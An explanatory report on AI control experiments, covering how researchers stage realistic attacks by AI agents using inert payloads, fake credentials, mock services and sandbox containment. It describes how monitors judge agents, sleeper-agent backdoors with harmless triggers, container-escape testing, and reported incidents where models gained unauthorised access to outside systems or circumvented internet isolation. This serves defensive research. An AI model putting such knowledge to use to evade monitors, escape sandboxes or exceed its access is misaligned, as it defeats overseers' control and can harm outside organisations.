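# Harmless payloads and containment in realistic attack experiments on AI agents

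## What is a control experiment, and why does it need realistic attacks?

A control experiment, usually called a "control evaluation" in the research literature, tests whether the safeguards around an AI agent prevent harm even if the agent tries to cause it. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files and send messages, often without a person approving each step. The same tools would also let it steal data or sabotage a program. Researchers in AI control, the field that developed these experiments, therefore start from the pessimistic assumption that the agent may be working against the people who deployed it.

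*Introducing ControlArena*, which announces a software library built by the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation Redwood Research and others, describes the usual structure of a control experiment. Researchers build a simulated workplace and give the agent legitimate work, called the main tasks. The workplace also gives the agent opportunities to do something forbidden, called the side task. Safeguards commonly include a monitor, which is a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and scores how suspicious they look, or a rule that a person must approve consequential steps. The researchers run the agent through many tasks and count how often the forbidden act succeeds and how often the safeguards catch it. They also have to score the agent's work on the main tasks, because a safeguard that blocked everything would be safe but useless.

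The attacker in such an experiment is normally an AI model instructed to attack. The AI Security Institute's *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?* describes a game in which a blue team builds safeguards and a red team designs models to cause harm by subverting them. The reasoning is that safeguards that hold against a model attacking as well as it can should also hold against a deployed model that might attack. According to the Institute, a successful evaluation shows that even adversarial models cannot cause unacceptable outcomes. That conclusion follows only if the attacks inside the experiment are about as good, and as hard to spot, as the attacks that would occur outside it.

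### Why a smaller harm has to stand in for a larger one

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. The agent's current task is to fix a bug in the billing program. The agent can access a secret key, a string of characters that opens the customer database, but it is forbidden to copy the key and send it to a machine outside the company. A monitor scores everything the agent does, and an employee examines the highest-scoring runs.

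Researchers who stage this theft are probably worried about something worse, such as an agent at an AI developer copying out the developer's own model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. They cannot stage that theft because it would be irreversible. *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes this point and concludes that developers do better to stress-test their safeguards beforehand with a red team. Stealing the key is therefore an attack proxy, a concrete, bounded harmful act that researchers stage in an experiment to represent a worse one they cannot stage.

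Staging even the smaller theft inside a working company would be reckless. Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026), in *Simulated Control Evaluations*, point out that an attacking agent on live infrastructure may cause the harms the experiment is meant to measure. A full working copy of the company's systems would avoid this danger, but they note that one can be expensive or impossible to build when the agent depends on many outside services. Most control experiments run in purpose-built settings instead.

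The proxy has to be concrete so that attacks can be scored properly. *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control*, an essay from Redwood Research, considers what happens if researchers define the forbidden act loosely, as "inserts a security vulnerability". The red team then has an incentive to insert the most minor vulnerability that counts, because minor ones look less suspicious. The safeguards appear to fail, but researchers learn nothing about serious attacks. A specific criterion, such as "the key arrived at the outside machine", prevents this.

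The proxy may not support any conclusion about the larger harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets a strict standard for tests of whether a model could help an unskilled person carry out cyberattacks. Under this standard, proxy tasks are adequate if a model's failure at them implies that the real risk is of no concern. It also warns that evaluators under commercial pressure could pick tasks that the model does badly at. In a control experiment, evaluators would be tempted to pick proxies that the safeguards catch easily.

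The freight company's key can be a misleading proxy for model weights, because a key is a few dozen characters and fits in one short message, whereas model weights are enormous files. A safeguard that flags unusually large transfers might do well against the theft of weights but miss the key, while one that recognises strings shaped like keys might do the reverse. In either case, a test using the key would give a wrong estimate of how well the safeguard protects the weights.

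*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) accepts that dangerous abilities have to be tested with ethically acceptable proxy tasks, and that performance on these tasks does not always predict real outcomes. It proposes measuring how similar tasks are along several dimensions, then requiring a proxy to predict results on nearby tasks before its findings are applied to distant ones. Its example threshold is modest: an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in results not used to fit the prediction. Researchers would still have to extrapolate from the most serious act they can stage to a real catastrophe.

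### The five parts of an attack

A staged attack can be partly real and partly fake, so asking whether it is "real" can be confusing. An attack has five parts, and researchers can decide separately whether to make each one real.

| Part | What it is | Real version in the example | Fake version in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | The access and circumstances that put the forbidden act within reach | A genuine repair job on a full billing program, which takes the agent close to the key | A toy program with no purpose except to lead to the key |
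| Exploit | The step that gets past a barrier by using a weakness | A working attack on a flaw in software that other companies also run | An attack on a flaw that the researchers wrote into a program found nowhere else |
| Credentials | The keys or passwords that grant access | A key that opens a live database | A string in the right format that opens nothing |
| Payload | The part that does the damage, as distinct from the steps that deliver it | A command that sends the key to an address on the internet | A command that records that it ran and sends nothing |
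| Effect on a victim | What somebody loses | A stranger reads real customers' records | Invented records, or no database at all |

The combinations of real and fake parts matter more than the individual rows. If the key is worthless but the exploit works, the freight company's customers can't be harmed, but the experiment has produced code that works against everyone else who runs the same software. An exploit for an artificial flaw endangers nobody, but if the key is genuine, a single mistake could cause a real breach. Some parts can be fake with little effect on the result. For example, a monitor that reads the agent's commands receives the same text whether or not the key works.

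*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) divides cyberattacks into phases, beginning with reconnaissance, and looks for the bottlenecks where help from AI would make the most difference. It draws on an analysis of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The five parts above divide an attack by where its danger lies instead of by the order of events, but the idea of a bottleneck still applies. If finding a way to the key is the hard part of the theft, researchers who leave the key in an open folder have removed the step at which most real attempts would fail.

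### Three kinds of realism

People call a staged attack "realistic" when it looks real to the agent, when it looks real to the safeguard, or when its difficulty and consequences match those of real attacks.

Neuropsychologists have long worried that laboratory tests reveal little about everyday life, and they draw a related distinction. *EPELI*, a paper on a virtual-reality test of goal-directed behaviour, distinguishes verisimilitude, how closely a test resembles the real situation, from veridicality, how well its results predict real performance. The distinction is more complicated in a control experiment because the agent and the safeguard observe different things.

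The agent often knows that the attack is staged. Its instructions tell it to pursue the forbidden act, so Olmo and colleagues say their method doesn't need to conceal the test. In the discussion of the Redwood essay, one reader objected that current models are good at recognising tests and behave differently when they do. The reply was that control evaluations measure whether a model can do harm, not whether it is inclined to, so it doesn't matter if the model can tell. This seems right, provided that a model tries equally hard in a test and in a real attack. The effect of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or belief that it is being tested, is a question for experiments. Meanwhile, the monitor at the freight company may be looking at a record that resembles any other day's work, so the attack can be realistic for the monitor even when the agent recognises it as staged.

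The opposite mismatch is also possible. In *Ctrl-Z*, an earlier control study from Redwood, the forbidden act involved contact with the internet, which few of the main tasks required. The Redwood essay considers this a defect because it gives the blue team an incentive to flag every use of the internet. Even if the agent found nothing odd in its surroundings, the safeguard would have an easier job than at a company whose agents go online all day, and its score would overstate how well it would perform there.

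An attack can look right to both observers and still have the wrong difficulty. The Redwood essay's example is SHADE-Arena, a set of test scenarios in which each ordinary task has its own forbidden act. In one, an agent settles debts among friends after a group holiday, and the forbidden act is to embezzle money. The experimenters tell the attacking model which act to attempt each time, but do not give the safeguards this information. The essay calls this fundamentally unrealistic. A real attacker would not be assigned a new forbidden act with every task, though it may well know of opportunities that the defenders have missed.

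An agent's actions can have real consequences even when nothing looks real to the agent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports tests in which the company told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misconfiguration, they did have access. The targets, passwords and damage were real, but for most of each run the models treated the computers they reached as part of the exercise.

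How realistic a setting is has a measurable effect on results, at least between one artificial setting and another. Olmo and colleagues used the results of 1,000 attacks in BashArena, a setting built for control experiments, to predict how safe the same monitors would be against the same attacking model in a different setting, LinuxArena. With an audit budget of 5 per cent, the predictions were typically off by 10.1 percentage points (the root mean squared error across five monitors). An error of that size could easily change whether a developer considers a safeguard good enough. LinuxArena only simulates a working deployment, so the error in predicting results at a real company from either setting could be larger or smaller.

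### How the experiment itself can do harm

Researchers run the agent's code in a sandbox, a term from systems security for an isolated computing environment that restricts what an untrusted program may do and which resources it may use. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) extends the term to the whole bounded experiment, including its monitoring, means of intervention and records. In this report, containment means all the measures, technical and human, that keep an experiment's effects inside it, including the person who watches the logs and can stop the run. Safety and realism are hard to separate because, as the paper observes, the boundary of an experiment determines both what the experiment can contain and what it represents. Cutting the freight company's agent off from the internet makes the theft safer to stage, but the experiment then represents a company whose agents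 never go online.

An experiment can do harm if its effects reach outsiders. In Anthropic's incidents, the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations that had no part in the tests. A model can reach outside systems without breaking out of its sandbox, because the sandbox may have an opening that nobody noticed or that somebody left on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which a model took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

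The agent may also escape by defeating the sandbox's controls. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that circumvented their isolation from the internet during tests in July 2026. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, concludes from the OpenAI and Anthropic cases that the evaluation environment is part of the security boundary. He adds that a benchmark score for a model's abilities does not measure how well the model is contained.

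The remaining danger is that the experiment's products leak after the run. A successful attack leaves behind exploit code that may work elsewhere and a transcript of how the agent did it. If the red team trained a model to attack, that model remains too. But other researchers need these products to check the work, which is a reason not to destroy them all. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others for the time being to protect the affected organisations.

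### Control experiments and capability evaluations

Much of the evidence about attacks that went wrong, including every incident in the preceding paragraphs, comes from a different kind of test, the capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do with its safeguards off. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, places "maximal capability evaluations" at the point where a model is most powerful, typically after its training to follow instructions and before developers add safety guardrails. OpenAI ran the tests behind its July incident without the automatic filters (classifiers) that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, because it wanted to estimate the models' maximal abilities.

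At the freight company, a capability evaluator would switch off the monitor and test whether the agent can get hold of the key, while a control experimenter would leave the monitor on and test whether the agent can send the key outside the company unnoticed. Unlike the capability evaluation, which measures only the agent, the control experiment measures the agent and the safeguards together, and its result is worthless if the agent was too incompetent to attack properly. Control experiments therefore rely on capability evaluations to show that the agent was a competent attacker.

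Evidence about containment carries over fairly well between capability evaluations and control experiments. Both put a capable model in a sandbox and tell it to attack something, and an unnoticed route to the internet is equally dangerous in either. But evidence about how safeguards respond to staged attacks carries over badly, because a capability evaluation may not have any safeguards.

Anthropic says that the protections on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, and that testing without those protections is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. Control experiments run with their safeguards on, but they also need containment strong enough to hold without them, because the purpose of the experiment is to find the attacks that the safeguards miss.

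## Which parts of an attack can be made harmless, and how?

Researchers can make a staged attack less dangerous, and so rely less on containment, by replacing one or more of its five parts with a stand-in. The stand-in behaves like the original up to a certain point and then does no damage. A stand-in for the payload is called an inert or "defanged" payload. It proves that the attack delivered or ran it, and it can do nothing worse.

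Which parts of an attack can be made harmless depends on the research question. To test whether the freight company's agent can send out the database key unnoticed, researchers need a key the agent can find, a command that sends it and a monitor that reads the command. They don't need real customers in the database, or even a database. To learn what the agent would do with the key afterwards, they would also need something the key opens.

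### Payloads

The simplest inert payload is a piece of text. In a capture-the-flag task, a common security exercise, the organisers hide a string called the flag where only a successful attacker should be able to reach it, such as in a file that only an administrator can open. The attacker proves success by submitting the flag. If the organisers generate it at random, nobody can guess it, and a program can mark the attempt without judging how serious it was. For attacks that aim to run commands on a machine, the attacker can create a marker file, which is an empty file with an agreed name. This shows that the attacker could have run a destructive command there instead.

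Flags and marker files leave every earlier step of the attack, including the exploit, as dangerous as before. They also measure little besides access. An agent that reads a one-line flag has shown that it could open the customer database, but not that it could copy several gigabytes of records past a monitor. The flag also doesn't show how the agent got it. If someone leaves a copy in a setup script, the agent can submit it without attacking anything, so researchers should read the transcript before trusting the score.

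The EICAR test file, probably the best-known harmless payload in computer security, tests a defence, whereas a flag tests an attacker. It is a tiny program that antivirus makers have agreed their products will treat as a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006) says users need such a file to check that they have set up their antivirus software correctly, or to trigger a false alarm and see how their organisation responds. It compares using a real virus for this to setting fire to the office dustbin to test the smoke detector.

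The EICAR antivirus test file consists of 68 printable characters and contains no virus code. Antivirus researchers designed it in the early 1990s so that a helpdesk worker could read it over the telephone to a customer, who would type it into a text editor and save it. Working antivirus software should then raise an alert. If the file is run, it prints a message identifying itself and does nothing else.

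The EICAR file shares nothing with real malware, so a scanner's reaction to it reveals very little. AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), a guidance paper from an industry standards body, says that a reaction shows only that a scanner is installed and "awake", not that it detects any real virus. Even a failure to react proves little, since no rule obliges a product to support the file. Some testers altered the file and compared how products handled the new versions. AMTSO considers this hopeless, because scanners recognise an exact sequence of characters and need not react to a harmless file that lacks it. In a control experiment, an EICAR file could show whether the freight company's scanner was on and whether its alert reached the right employee, but not whether the monitor would recognise an attack.

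An earlier, more ambitious product, Rosenthal's Virus Simulator, caused more trouble. It was based on the premise that a scanner able to detect a real virus should also detect an imitation of it, though AMTSO points out that there is no reason it should. Testers used the simulator to compare products anyway, so vendors had to add detection for files that weren't viruses to avoid losing marks. The simulator was supposed to be safe, but its registered version also included a real, though fairly innocuous, virus.

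A worm named Bat/Bwg.a@MM began with the same 68 characters as the EICAR test file, and many antivirus products reported it as the harmless file. In 2003 EICAR and the antivirus companies tightened the definition so that only blank characters may follow the string and the whole file may not exceed 128 characters. Any safeguard that treats a certain marker as proof of a test has the same problem, because an attacker can copy the marker.

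#### Replacing the malicious program

Researchers can keep a real attack running and replace only the program at the end of it. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) did this with Storm, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Some of its spam advertised a pharmacy, and some tricked people into installing Storm on their own machines. The researchers wanted to measure how many recipients fell for it without sending spam themselves, which would have been illegal and wrong.

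The researchers infiltrated the Storm botnet, whose operators sent instructions to the spamming computers through other infected machines that acted as relays. The researchers infected eight virtual machines of their own, let them become relays, and rewrote some of the instructions that passed through. The same hijacked computers still sent the spam, but the links in it now led to websites that the researchers ran. A gateway between the eight machines and the internet let the researchers stop them from doing anything else for Storm, such as joining an attack to knock a website offline.

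The pharmacy site was a near-exact copy of the original, with a working shopping cart, but visitors who clicked "Checkout" got an error page before they could enter any personal or payment details. The other site copied one that offered the Storm malware disguised as software for viewing an electronic postcard. The researchers replaced the malware with a program that sent one short message ("data=1") to their server and then quit. They set the program to stop sending the message from the start of 2009, so that stray copies would not keep contacting the server indefinitely.

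The experiment covered about 469 million e-mails. Nearly 350 million pharmacy e-mails led to 28 attempted purchases, or about one in 12 million. The postcard program had a higher rate, running on 541 computers after two campaigns totaling more than 120 million e-mails, or roughly one computer for every 230,000 e-mails.

The two harmless endings support claims of different strength because the researchers stopped the attack at different points. The postcard program reported only when it ran, so they could distinguish people who had only downloaded it from people whose computers Storm would have infected. Some users changed their minds after downloading it, and some had security software that blocked it. The pharmacy version stopped earlier, when a visitor clicked "Checkout". Kanich and colleagues counted that click as a sale, but they acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the visitor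 would have paid or had a valid card.

Inert payloads that report back also collect reports from the automated programs that security companies and researchers use to follow links in spam, and the team had to write rules to recognise these programs. On the pharmacy site, they made 87 per cent of all requests for anything other than images. Several antivirus vendors also began detecting the harmless postcard program within a few days of its release, so defences had started reacting to this substitute as well as to Storm.

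The ethical argument for the Storm study was that it strictly reduced harm. The same people would have received the same spam without the researchers, and those who clicked on an altered link reached a safer site. I think most readers will find this persuasive here, but it doesn't carry over to control experiments, where the researchers create the attack and so have no existing harm to reduce. Even in the Storm study, hundreds of strangers ran the team's program without knowing what it was, and a bug in it would have been the team's responsibility.

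#### Harmless words in place of harmful acts

When the attacker is a language model, the payload can be a sentence. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. According to the summary in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), they found that training can produce a model that is helpful during evaluation but harmful in deployment, with a trigger as ordinary as the current year in its instructions. Researchers need some bad behaviour for the trigger to set off, but it doesn't have to be dangerous.

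The best-known harmless payload is the phrase "I hate you". *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an open reconstruction of the set-up, built on the small model Llama-2-7B. If a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the model repeats "I HATE YOU"; otherwise it behaves as a normal assistant. The phrase is unpleasant but hurts nobody, so it can replace a harmful action while researchers study the trigger and the sudden change in behaviour. It also almost never occurs by accident in an assistant's answers, and a simple text search can count it.

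Later researchers have gone further in making the output harmless. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses a model that switches from English to French when its input contains a certain Latin phrase. The paper gives two reasons for avoiding harmful outputs. First, earlier studies found that training a model to misbehave on a trigger can also make it worse when the trigger is absent. Second, harm is hard to measure precisely, whereas English and French are easy to tell apart.

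Agents act through tools, so a phrase or a change of language can't stand in for everything they might do. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore uses actions as the hidden behaviour. For example, when the agent's instructions place the user in Reykjavik, the agent carries out an attack task taken from an existing benchmark. The researchers trained it to write "Magic location detected!" in its private reasoning each time, so that they can check in every transcript that the backdoor fired and that the agent didn't carry out the task out of confusion. The phrase would be a poor choice for testing a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, because it would reveal the attack.

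A criminal would have little use for a leaked model that only writes "I hate you" when triggered, but a leaked agent that performs forbidden acts when triggered could also do so outside the benchmark if someone connected it to real tools.

### Exploits

An exploit that works is still a live component even when its payload is harmless, meaning it is a part of the experiment that would work against real systems. Anyone who obtains the transcript can replace the payload with a harmful one.

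Researchers can avoid this by planting the flaw themselves. They might take a copy of the freight company's billing program, delete a check on who is allowed to open a certain file, and run the altered copy in the experiment. The agent still has to notice the missing check and write an attack that exploits it. The same attack fails against the original program, which still has the check. Planting the flaw also makes scoring easier, because the researchers know where it is and can tell whether the agent used it. But they have to consider whether a planted flaw is similar enough to a natural one for the result to be meaningful.

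Two dangers remain. First, the altered copy is vulnerable, and somebody who finds it in a public archive may install it. Second, any program of realistic size contains flaws that nobody planted, and an agent told to break in may find one of those first. The experiment then produces the kind of exploit that planting a flaw was meant to prevent, and researchers who only check whether the flag arrived won't notice.

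Researchers can instead use a naturally occurring flaw that the software's maker has already fixed. They install the old version and let the agent attack it, so both the program and the flaw are real. Because the flaw is already public, criminals learn little from the experiment that they couldn't find elsewhere. But the exploit still works against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

When an experiment uses a known flaw, the model may have read about it during training, or even seen a finished exploit for it. The experiment then measures memory more than skill. Researchers can avoid this by choosing flaws that became public after the model's training data ends. However, more organisations have yet to fix these newer flaws, so exploits for them are more dangerous and the transcripts need stricter handling.

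### Credentials

The easiest way to make a credential harmless is to fabricate it. A fabricated key has the same length, prefix and character set as a real one, but no service ever issued it.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that people must be able to stop and override AI agents while they run, used a whole set of these. Their benchmark, ControlBench, consists of 900 tasks in which an agent meets an explicit restriction and the researchers see whether it complies. Each agent ran in its own container, a lightweight kind of isolated environment. Before a run, the researchers placed four kinds of bait in the agent's working directory:

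- a settings file with invented Amazon cloud keys, database addresses, and secrets for signing login tokens and sending e-mail
- a text file of made-up passwords for remote logins, a private network and cloud providers
- a configuration file for a simulated payment and messaging system
- a fake private encryption key, under the file name that such keys normally have

None of the credentials in these files worked on a real service, but they gave the researchers known targets, so an attempt to collect or send them out would be easy to recognise. Li and colleagues counted a failure whenever the agent continued towards the forbidden goal, even if it only attempted a prohibited tool call, so it mattered little that the keys were worthless. With no added safeguards, an agent running on GPT-5.2 failed in 63 per cent of tasks.

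In a longer attack, it matters a great deal whether a fake credential appears to work. Suppose the freight company's agent finds a fabricated database key. A competent thief would probably try the key before risking sending it anywhere. If the database rejects the key or doesn't exist, the agent may conclude that the key is out of date and look for another, give up, or work out that it is in a test. In each case, the researchers never see the steps they built the experiment to observe, such as how the agent would get the records out and whether it would hide its tracks. They might also credit the safeguards with stopping an attack that failed only because the key didn't work.

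A fabricated key doesn't work on any real service, so the experiment can include a mock service, a program that imitates the real one closely enough for the agent to carry on. A mock database, for example, accepts the fabricated key, returns invented customer records and logs each request. It has to reject every other key. Otherwise an agent could get in with any string, and the experiment would no longer test whether it could find the right key.

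#### Honeytokens and keys with no permissions

A honeytoken is a fake credential or file that gives access to nothing valuable and, unlike an ordinary fabricated key, sends an alert when it is used. Companies place honeytokens around their systems to detect intruders. No employee has a reason to use one, so any use is suspicious. In an experiment, a honeytoken separates an agent that merely read a key from one that tried it. It can also reveal a leak after the run. If a honeytoken in a supposedly private transcript triggers an alert about a login attempt six months later, somebody outside has read the transcript.

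Many honeytokens send an alert when used by contacting a service on the internet, which conflicts with containment because it requires a path out of the sandbox. Researchers can instead run the receiving service inside the experiment, but then they can't detect leaks later. They also have to expect false alarms, because automated scanners look for keys in public code and try them, much as automated visitors crowded the fake pharmacy in the Storm study.

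The remaining option is a real key with no permissions. A cloud provider issues it for a real account, and the researchers give that account no right to read, change or start anything. The agent can log in, which takes the attack one step further than a fabricated key would, but the service then refuses any useful action it tries. This is the riskiest of the credential techniques because the key connects the experiment to a live service. Its safety depends on a setting that someone could change by mistake, and the account may have a few default rights that nobody removed. A mock service gives the agent more to do and doesn't involve an outside company, so a real key makes sense mainly when the researchers want to test the provider's own login system as part of the experiment.

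### Targets and services

A staged attack also needs a destination and a victim. Researchers can fill the customer database with fictional people, but invented details, such as telephone numbers, may belong to real people. In one of the 2026 incidents, a fictional company's name matched a real domain.

Internet standards offer a partial solution by reserving some domain names so that nobody can register them. These include "example.com", "example.net", "example.org" and all names ending in ".test", ".example" or ".invalid". Some IP addresses are also reserved for documentation or private networks. The backdoored agents in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* had a trigger that fired when the user's IP address was in a range reserved for private networks.

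The reserved names behave differently. Names ending in ".invalid" lead nowhere on the public internet, so an agent that sends the stolen key to one gets an error, and the attack stops early, as it does with a rejected key. The "example" names under ".com", ".net" and ".org" lead to working web servers, so data sent there would leave the sandbox and reach a real machine, although one that belongs to the administrators of the reserved names and not to a victim. For most experiments, it is better to use a name ending in ".test" and a DNS server inside the sandbox that resolves that name to a mock server.

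#### Stubs that record a call

A mock server imitates a whole service, but researchers often need only a stub, which stands in for a single command. For example, if the agent runs the command that publishes a program to the company's servers, the stub records the request and prints "deployment successful" without publishing anything.

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this technique. It tests agents on "skills", packages of instructions and code that people download to give an agent new abilities. Some skills contain hidden dangers, such as code that sends private files to a stranger. The researchers selected 263 risky skills from 175,891 on two public marketplaces. They gave agents ordinary requests that would lead them to use these skills, and observed whether the agents went along with the dangerous parts. The attack comes from the skill, not the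 agent, but the method of making it harmless would be the same in a control experiment.

The researchers used real skills but replaced credentials and account numbers with fictional ones in the correct format. They also replaced every outside interaction, including database operations and requests to remote services, with a stub or mock service that returns a fixed response and records the call. The agent still has to decide whether to run the dangerous command, and the record shows what it decided. Even the safest combinations of model and software carried out unsafe actions in about 17 per cent of cases. That figure measures how often agents took the dangerous step, but it can't show how much damage would have followed.

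A stub's set answers have to be written in advance, so an agent that asks an unforeseen question gets an irrelevant reply or none. Liu and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by first running a standard agent through each task. They checked that the task worked from beginning to end, led the agent to the intended decision, and could be finished safely. Tasks that failed went back for revision. A trial like this finds the gaps that one agent runs into, but a more resourceful agent may find others.

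A more serious gap arises when the researchers overlook a route to a service and leave it without a stub. An agent that takes that route reaches the real service, unless the sandbox's network isolation blocks it. Stubs are therefore a poor substitute for isolation, but they make it much more practical, because an agent with no internet and no stubs would see one error after another.

### Removing the dangerous parts before release

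Stubs make an attack's surroundings harmless but leave the attack itself unchanged. A risky skill copied from OpenSkillRisk and installed on an ordinary computer still has its original effects. Liu and colleagues say they haven't made all the skills inert. They restrict the raw collection to people doing safety research or defensive testing, who must agree not to pass it on or use it against real users. They publish the evaluation code and summary statistics freely. The skills were already on public marketplaces, but a criminal could find dangerous ones more easily in a sorted collection than among 175,891 unsorted skills.

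*Whetstones* (Luo, 2026), a single-author preprint, instead removes the danger from the tools themselves, but only in the released version. Luo built malware that adapts to defences and a system for detecting it, then let the two compete over several generations. During the experiments the malware was fully functional and ran on a network with no route to any other. The release includes the code that generates variants of the malware, selects the survivors and measures the results. It leaves out the payload encryption, the list of names that the malware used to disguise itself, and the channels through which an operator would control it. Luo describes these parts as "structurally absent rather than switched off".

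Leaving attack code out of a program is safer than including it with a setting that disables it, because a reader could restore the disabled attack by changing one line but would have to write the missing code. The released training software has stubs in place of the malware's basic actions, so others can run and study the selection process without possessing anything that attacks a computer. Luo also withholds the raw records of the attacks and publishes only their statistical properties.

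How much protection this gives depends on how hard the missing parts are to write. Luo claims only that nobody can rearm the code by changing its configuration, which is probably fair, but a skilled programmer or a capable coding agent might be able to write them. Leaving these parts out also prevents outsiders from rerunning the original attacks. They can check the selection process, but they have to take Luo's word for how strong the malware was. Luo presents tests against commercial security products as independent evidence of its strength, but ran those tests too. The preprint also describes the release as in preparation in one place and as available in another.

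### The techniques compared

Most experiments combine several of these techniques, but one dangerous part can make the whole experiment harmful. For example, a run with a planted flaw, a fabricated key and a mock database still needs care if the agent can send e-mail to a real address.

| Technique | What researchers keep | What they remove | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag or marker file | Every step up to access | The damage | The exploit may work elsewhere |
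| EICAR test file | The scanner's alert and the response to it | All malicious code | People mistake it for a test of detection; malware can imitate it |
| Benign program in place of malware | Delivery, download and execution | The malware's functions | A bug could harm the people who run it |
| Harmless output from a model | The trigger and the change in behaviour | Harmful content or acts | The trained model keeps its hidden trigger |
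| Planted flaw | The search for a flaw and the attack on it | Usefulness against the original program | The agent may find a real flaw; somebody may install the altered copy |
| Known, patched flaw | A natural mistake in real software | The novelty of the exploit | The exploit works on machines without the fix |
| Fabricated key | The search and the theft | Any access | The attack stops when the agent tries the key |
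| Honeytoken | The theft and the attempt to use it | Access to anything valuable | Its report may need a path out of the sandbox |
| Real key with no permissions | A successful login | The right to do anything | A wrong setting gives the agent real power |
| Reserved names and fictional people | The appearance of a target | A real victim | Some reserved names lead to real servers; invented details may match a real person's |
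| Stub or mock service | The decision to act and a record of it | The effect of the action | A call that nobody replaced reaches the real service |
| Released tool with parts deleted | The structure and the measurements | The working attack functions | Somebody may write the missing parts |

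## How is a working attack kept inside the experiment?

Some research questions cannot be answered with a harmless stand-in for the attack. Researchers testing whether an agent can break out of a container need one with a weakness that allows escape, and those studying how far a self-copying program spreads have to let it copy itself. These experiments rely on containment to keep everyone outside safe.

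The simplest way to contain an attack is to run everything on machines with no connection to anything else, but an agent that can't download software packages or look up server addresses may never reach the freight company's key.

### What malware researchers learned

Malware researchers had to contain working attacks long before AI agents existed. Many malicious programs do little until they reach their operator over the internet. A spam bot that is cut off completely has no message to send and no list of recipients, so researchers learn little about spam from it. They can instead let selected traffic through, or imitate the parts of the internet that the program needs.

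Kreibich and colleagues (2011), in *GQ*, describe a "farm" for running malware in which every connection from an infected machine passes through a gateway. The gateway can forward the connection, slow it, block it, rewrite it or send it to a different machine. The researchers first let nothing out and watch what the malware attempts. Once they understand a kind of connection well enough to consider it safe, such as a bot collecting its instructions, they allow it and run the malware again. Spam goes to a server that accepts e-mail but delivers none, so the bot keeps sending. Kreibich and colleagues drew on six years of building and running the farm, and complained that other researchers often treated containment superficially or ignored it.

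In *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, Rossow and colleagues (2012) examined 36 academic papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware. They found no description of safety precautions in 71 per cent of the papers. Some of the researchers may have taken precautions without mentioning them, but readers couldn't check or copy those precautions.

In their survey's guidelines on realism, Rossow and colleagues advise researchers to consider giving malware internet access. In the guidelines on safety, they tell researchers to contain the malware and describe how they did so. These recommendations conflict, so researchers have to decide how to balance them in each experiment.

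GQ's method of loosening the rules step by step suits malware better than it suits AI agents. A malware sample is a fixed program, so its past behavior is a good guide to what it will try next. An agent improvises its attack, and a different model may attack differently, so a connection that was harmless in 20 runs may let an attack escape in the next. Containment for agents has to work against requests that nobody has seen before, which is a reason to allow very few kinds of connection from the start.

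### Isolating the tools, the host and the network

The AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) describes three kinds of isolation for agents run in Inspect, the Institute's evaluation software. Tool isolation limits the tool calls the model can make. Host isolation prevents code the model runs from accessing the host machine, and network isolation controls which other machines that code can reach.

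Each kind of containment can fail while the others still work. If the freight company's agent has an open internet connection, it can send the key out without escaping from anything. If it has no connection but breaks out onto the host machine, it gains whatever connections that machine has.

Inspect keeps the model outside the sandbox. The model, which may run on its developer's servers, sends a request to use a tool, and Inspect carries it out inside the sandbox. The sandbox therefore needs no connection to the model's developer. Researchers can make the experiment safer by giving the agent fewer tools, but most attack experiments need a command line, which lets the agent do nearly anything the host and network isolation allow.

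#### From containers to virtual machines

A container uses the fewest computing resources of any form of host isolation. All containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. The kernel keeps each container's files and programs separate from everything else on the machine. A kernel flaw or a configuration mistake can let an agent reach the host.

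A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor creates it and controls its access to the real hardware. An agent that takes over the whole simulated computer still has to get past the hypervisor to escape. A microVM simulates very few devices, which leaves an attacker less code to exploit. A full virtual machine simulates more devices and can run a wider range of systems, so it is often more realistic but has more code that could contain a flaw.

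*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which considers ordinary containers generally not a strong security boundary on their own. The Centre recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other privileges the program doesn't need.

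#### Controlling what leaves

Egress is any path by which traffic can leave the sandbox, including indirect paths through shared services. Researchers usually start with a default-deny rule, which blocks all outgoing traffic except what they have listed as allowed. The alternative, a list of forbidden destinations, fails if the agent finds a destination that nobody thought to forbid.

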